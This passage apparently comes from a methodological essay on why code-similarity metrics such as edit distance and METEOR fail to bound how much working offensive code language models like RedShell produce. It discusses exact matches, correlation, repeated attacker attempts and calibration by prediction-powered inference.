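Three examples from earlier sections rule out such a low threshold because they fail despite their high scores. The line counter with a missing bracket scored 0.97, the assembly snippet with the wrong register scored 0.96, and the test for odd numbers that picked out even ones scored 0.94.

Even with the threshold raised to 0.99, a script that doesn't run can pass. One wrong character in a text of n characters gives a similarity of 1 − 1/n, so any script longer than 100 characters still scores above 0.99 with a single fatal typo. A script of 250 lines with 40 characters each would score 0.9999. A long enough broken script will exceed any threshold below 1.

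The upper-bound argument also fails, because correct code can score low. The correct instructions for copying a register scored 0.31, and the working line counter scored 0.41. Liguori and colleagues give another example, in which a correct Python comparison of two strings scored 0.47 because it was written differently from the reference.

Working code can also score arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose a model copies the 18-character line `if count % 2 != 0:` and then adds a 162-character comment, which Python ignores. Turning the output into the reference takes 162 deletions, so the similarity is 1 − 162/180 = 0.10. A comment ten times as long would lower the similarity to about 0.01.

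It is reasonable to want a threshold above which most outputs work, especially if models rarely write such long comments. But this replaces a bound with an estimate of how often high-scoring code works, and that estimate has to come from running code in the same language, preferably from the same model.

### What an exact match proves

Only a similarity score of exactly 1 gives a valid lower bound on what an attacker could run. An output identical to a working reference will also work under the same conditions, so the model has produced that working snippet at least once.

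The bound depends on the reference. Cotroneo and colleagues assume that their references are reliable, and argue that anyone who doubts them would also have to doubt the models' training data. Some doubt is justified for PowerShell, because some of the references would not run as written. The assembly and Python references have passed a partial check. Liguori and colleagues' reviewers assessed outputs without the references, and rejected none that exactly matched one.

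A model may also produce an exact match from memory. In Liguori and colleagues' assembly collection, 3,715 descriptions share 2,542 distinct snippets, so the same code often appears under more than one description. Because the researchers split the collection at random, a model could have seen the answer to a test item during training under a different description. The Python collection has less repetition, with 14,034 distinct snippets among 15,540 items.

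Whether memorization matters depends on the claim. A memorized snippet runs as well as a newly written one, so the model can still supply it to an attacker. But if the snippet came from a public website, the attacker could have copied it from there, and its similarity to the reference code is weak evidence that the model could write code for an unfamiliar target.

The bound is also loose. For Python, only 27% of outputs matched their references exactly, although reviewers judged 59% correct. It would be convenient if evaluators could multiply the exact-match rate by a fixed number to correct for this, but the ratio varies too much. The table includes two results from Lachaux and colleagues' tests of programs translated between languages:

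| Task | Exact match | Correct | Correct ÷ exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive assembly | 41% | 53% | 1.3 |
| Offensive Python | 27% | 59% | 2.2 |
| Java to C++ | 24.7% | 80.9% | 3.3 |
| C++ to Java | 3.1% | 60.9% | 20 |

An evaluator who finds that 3% of a model's outputs match exactly can't tell whether about 4% of them work or about 60%.

### RedShell's scores beside those of wrong code

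RedShell's headline scores are lower than the average scores of assembly and Python code that reviewers judged to be wrong:

| Outputs | Edit-distance similarity | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| All of RedShell's PowerShell | above 0.50 | above 0.40 |
| Wrong assembly | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Wrong Python | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Seven of RedShell's ten scripts had the intended effect when testers ran them, so it would be wrong to conclude that its code doesn't work. The studies also differ in ways that affect the scores.

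One difference is that assembly snippets are so short and rigid that even wrong ones resemble their references, while a PowerShell command can differ from its reference in more ways.

Liguori and colleagues also prepared their data in a way that probably raised the scores of wrong outputs. Their software replaced many of the names and values in a description with numbered placeholders before a model saw it, then put the originals back into the model's code. An output with the wrong instruction could therefore still contain the right names and numbers. If RedShell had to write these details itself, its wrong outputs would tend to score lower. Differences in how the programs split code into tokens could also change the METEOR scores.

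A short calculation confirms that the averages don't carry over. If working outputs average a, broken ones average b, and all outputs together average m, then:

share that works = (m − b) ÷ (a − b)

With the Python averages for edit distance (0.91 for correct outputs, 0.66 for wrong ones and 0.81 overall), the formula gives 60%, close to the 59% that reviewers found. With RedShell's average of 0.56 in place of 0.81, it gives −40%, which is impossible. PowerShell must have different averages for working code, broken code or both, and nobody has published them. Here are three combinations that would all produce an overall average of 0.56:

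| Average for working code | Average for broken code | Share that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 15% |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 43% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 60% |

The headline score is therefore ambiguous. It is compatible with a model that usually fails and with one that usually succeeds.

### Why a correlation of 0.69 is not a bound

Edit distance did best of the overlap metrics in Cotroneo and colleagues' study of offensive assembly, where its correlation with human verdicts averaged 0.69 across five models. Most researchers would call that fairly strong, but a correlation only describes a general tendency, so it can't establish a bound, which must hold in every case.

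Suppose 71 out of 100 outputs work, which is the average share in that study. Here are two invented sets of scores:

| | Scores of the 71 working outputs | Scores of the 29 broken outputs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 71 score 1.00 | 14 score 0.97 and 15 score 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Set B | 54 score 1.00 and 17 score 0.30 | 29 score 0.30 | 0.69 |

In set A, nearly half of the broken outputs score 0.97, so a high score below 1 doesn't show that code works. In set B, almost a quarter of the working outputs score as low as every broken one, so a low score doesn't show that code fails. From the correlation alone, an evaluator couldn't tell which set was closer to the truth.

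Average edit distance is also not a reliable estimate of the share of code that works. For the five models in Cotroneo and colleagues' study, it differed from the share that people judged correct by 0.08 on average and by no more than 0.15. In Liguori and colleagues' study, the gap was 0.27 for assembly and 0.22 for Python. Even a small gap doesn't show that edit distance and human judgment agree on individual snippets because, as Cotroneo and colleagues point out, two methods can each call half of the snippets correct and still disagree about every one.

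### Whether the metric measures the right thing

A test has construct validity if it measures what its name suggests. Psychologists have long had to check for this when testing things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models and defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure.

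Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact matching was the most common scoring method, and 81.3% used it for at least part of the test. It is sensible when the answer is a number, as in their example of school mathematics problems, but much less so for code, which can be written correctly in many ways.

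Bean and colleagues separate a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In RedShell's similarity test, the phenomenon is semantic correctness, the task is to write a command from a description, and the metric is resemblance to one stored command. This metric doesn't support the claim that RedShell writes correct code, because resemblance also rewards things other than correctness.

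One of their recommendations is to measure only the phenomenon of interest, for instance by checking how much a required format affects the results. RedShell's similarity scores may not meet this standard, because training raised them far more than it raised the number of working scripts.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes a more direct check for automatic graders. Evaluators make some edits that should leave a verdict unchanged and others that should reverse it, then see whether the grader responds correctly to both. Edit distance does badly when this check is applied to the code that tests for odd numbers. Changing `!=` to `==` reverses what the code does but lowers the similarity score by only 0.06, while removing the comparison, which changes nothing for whole numbers, lowers it by 0.28. Researchers could run this check on any overlap metric with a few dozen harmless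 snippets before using the metric in a study.

### Why averages mislead about attackers

An average treats every output equally, but an attacker may need only one that works. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts could have a very low average similarity score. If it copied a working reference on those attempts and wrote nothing on the rest, its average would be 0.05. Another model might always write code that is 90% similar to the reference but broken in the same place. Its average would be 0.90, which is 18 times as high, but 50 attempts would produce no code that runs as written.

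Evaluators who sample only a few outputs will often miss an ability like this. Bessa and colleagues averaged RedShell's scores over three runs, and a model with a 5% chance of success would succeed at least once in three attempts only 14% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses a similar problem in safety testing, where some bad behaviour appears only under repeated sampling. Its method samples five outputs per prompt, then uses them to predict which prompts deserve many more. A behaviour that appears in 5% of outputs would show up in a sample of five about 23% of the time.

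The 92% figure is a best case for the attacker, because real attempts at the same task aren't independent. If a model lacks knowledge that a task requires, it may fail every time. Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one output and 70.2% with 100 outputs, but it would have solved practically all of them with 100 if every problem had been equally hard. A model that averages 5% on single attempts could succeed on anywhere from 5% to 92% of tasks after 50 attempts. It would stay at 5% if it always succeeded on one task in 20 and never on the others. Even when an attempt works, the attacker has to recognise it, and the failures may alert a defender.

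Attacks with several steps push the other way. If an attack has ten necessary steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is:

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

Someone who read the 90% success rate per step as the model's chance of completing the attack would greatly overestimate that chance. The effects of multiple steps and repeated attempts also combine. If an attacker can notice a failed step and retry it once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole ten-step attack succeeds 90% of the time. With a 5% chance per attempt and 50 attempts at each step, all ten steps succeed about 45% of the time.

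A bound on what an attacker could run depends on how often each step works, how much success varies between tasks, and whether the attacker can retry. Average similarity measures none of these. Evaluators can measure success rates and their variation by running code repeatedly, and they can include retries in the test by letting an agent see its own errors.

### Where overlap metrics are useful

Similarity scores are still useful for triage, where evaluators use them to choose which outputs to examine more closely. Cotroneo and colleagues report that overlap metrics take about 0.004 seconds per snippet. Scoring all 2,950 outputs in their study would take about 12 seconds, compared with 10 minutes for ACCA, their program for comparing what snippets do, and 16 hours for a person.

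Triage works well for accepting exact copies, which is how ACCA begins. Rejecting low scorers is riskier, as Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, found with written answers to questions. They compared ROUGE-L scores with human verdicts on 1,455 answers:

| ROUGE-L score | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share correct |
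|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 285 | 19 | 94% |
| Below 0.5 | 815 | 336 | 71% |

A high score was good evidence that an answer was right, and in at least one of the 19 exceptions the reference itself was wrong. But discarding every answer that scored below 0.5 would have lost 74% of the correct ones. A cutoff for code would also risk discarding answers that work, though the proportions will differ. That risk is more serious in a capability evaluation, where an unusual script that works may be the most important output.

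Overlap metrics can also compare similar models, such as two versions trained on the same data, but it is hard to tell a real improvement from noise. Evtikhiev and colleagues found that gaps of less than two points on a 100-point scale were often not statistically significant, even before they considered whether programmers agreed with the scores. These metrics suit the comparison between RedShell's own versions better than the one with ChatGPT 3.5 or DeepSeek's chatbot, because neither of those had trained on the collection that supplied the references.

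Even a correct ranking doesn't give a bound. If model A is better than model B, they might solve 90% and 80% of the tasks, or 2% and 1%. A developer can ignore the difference between these cases when choosing which version to keep, but not when deciding whether to release the model.

Overlap metrics are better suited to detecting copied code, because resemblance is then what evaluators want to measure. Evaluators can compare a model's output with public code or its training data. A long match suggests that the model remembered the text, so this check would help identify exact matches that come from memory. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that models have already seen the answers.

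Very short matches are weak evidence of copying, because any two programmers might write `i += 1`. A model can also copy a program's method while changing its names and layout, which would lower the overlap. Evaluators still have to run the code to find out what it does, wherever it came from.

### Calibrating similarity against code that evaluators ran

The most promising use is to combine the two kinds of evidence. Evaluators would run a random sample of the outputs, see how similarity relates to success in that sample, and use the relationship to improve their estimate for the rest. Statisticians call one version of this prediction-powered inference. As *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, it starts with the average of a cheap score and adds a correction for that score's bias. For code, the estimate would be:

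estimated success rate = w × (average similarity of the outputs not run) + average of (result − w × similarity) for the outputs run

The result is 1 if an output works and 0 if it fails, and w is the weight given to similarity. Suppose a model writes 1,000 scripts and evaluators run 100 chosen at random. Of those 100, 60 work, and the average similarity across all 100 is 0.58. The other 900 have an average similarity of 0.56. With w set to 1, the estimated share of scripts that work is 0.56 + (0.60 − 0.58) = 0.58. This is below the sample's 60% because the sampled scripts resembled the references slightly more than the rest did.

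For any fixed weight, the estimate is right on average, even if similarity is a biased guide to function. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared translation systems using only a language model's scores, without the correction. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. When they combined the same scores with human ratings, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

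How much work the method saves depends on the correlation. When evaluators have many more outputs than they run, and choose the best weight, the share of test runs they can save is about the square of the correlation between similarity and success. Applied to correlations from earlier sections, the rule gives these figures:

| Metric and code | Correlation | Approximate saving |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance, offensive assembly (Cotroneo and colleagues) | 0.69 | 48% |
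| Edit distance, offensive Python (Liguori and colleagues) | 0.57 | 32% |
| METEOR, offensive Python from Seq2Seq (Liguori and colleagues) | 0.38 | 14% |
| Edit distance, ordinary Python (Naik) | 0.19 | 4% |
| BLEU-4, offensive Python from CodeBERT (Liguori and colleagues) | 0.09 | 1% |

Nobody has published the correlation for PowerShell, so the saving there could fall anywhere in this range.

Researchers who have tried the method on text have saved less than they hoped. Chaganty and colleagues reduced the cost of evaluating summaries and answers by only 7% to 13%, and proved that no unbiased method could do better with the same metric and human judgements. Part of the problem was that the judges disagreed, which automated tests of code would mostly avoid. Gao and colleagues calculated that BLEU would save 1.3%, 1.4% and 0.5% of the human ratings in three sets of translations, while the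 best metrics would save 9% to 16%.

Replacing the overlap metric with a language model that reads the code may help less than expected. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier result that when a judge is only as accurate as the model it grades, correcting for the judge's bias can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Evaluators of the most capable models will often have no better judge available.

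A related method applies when evaluators have converted scores to pass or fail. For example, they might pass every output that scores above 0.80, then run a sample of outputs to measure how often working and broken code passes. If 80% of working outputs and 30% of broken ones pass, and half of all outputs pass, the share that works is (0.50 − 0.30) ÷ (0.80 − 0.30) = 40%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses such error rates in a statistical test that limits the chance of a false conclusion. The correction becomes unstable when working and broken code pass at similar rates, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

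### When calibration breaks

Calibration assumes that the outputs evaluators ran are representative of the ones they didn't. A relationship between similarity scores and successful execution learned from one-line commands may not hold for 250-line scripts, and METEOR's uneven results on offensive Python showed that the relationship can also differ between models.

Training a model to score well can also break the relationship between similarity and working code. Chaganty and colleagues describe a summarisation contest in which developers tuned their systems until the ROUGE scores were indistinguishable from those of human summaries, although people thought the summaries had hardly improved. A model trained to imitate a collection of scripts might similarly improve its similarity scores faster than its ability to write working code, so evaluators would have to recalibrate after training.

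Gao and colleagues found that the standard test can produce too many false positives when there are few human ratings, because it relies on approximations that need more data. Their alternative avoids one of these approximations but requires the score differences to be symmetrical. They also warn that choosing the weight and calculating the uncertainty from the same ratings can make the result look more precise than it is.

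The saving also depends on how many outputs evaluators leave unrun. If they run L outputs and leave U, the saving is multiplied by U ÷ (L + U). The original PowerShell test had about 113 items, few enough that evaluators might as well run them all. Running 50 would leave 63, so even a correlation of 0.69 would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 27%.

Calibration sometimes brings no benefit. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared scores from language-model judges with ratings by workers. Calibration removed nearly all of the average error, but so did predicting the same number every time without using the judges' scores. The calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Combining the judges' scores with a partial set of workers' ratings typically gave estimates no more precise than the ratings alone, and the confidence intervals were wider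 however many ratings the researchers used.

That study also cautions that calibration has to match the quantity evaluators want to estimate. Here the method estimates the average success rate for one set of tasks and one level of elicitation. It doesn't cover an attacker who trains the model further, gives it better tools or makes 50 attempts, so calibration can't provide an upper bound, however precise it becomes. A lower bound doesn't need calibration, because one working script in the sample shows that the model can write one.
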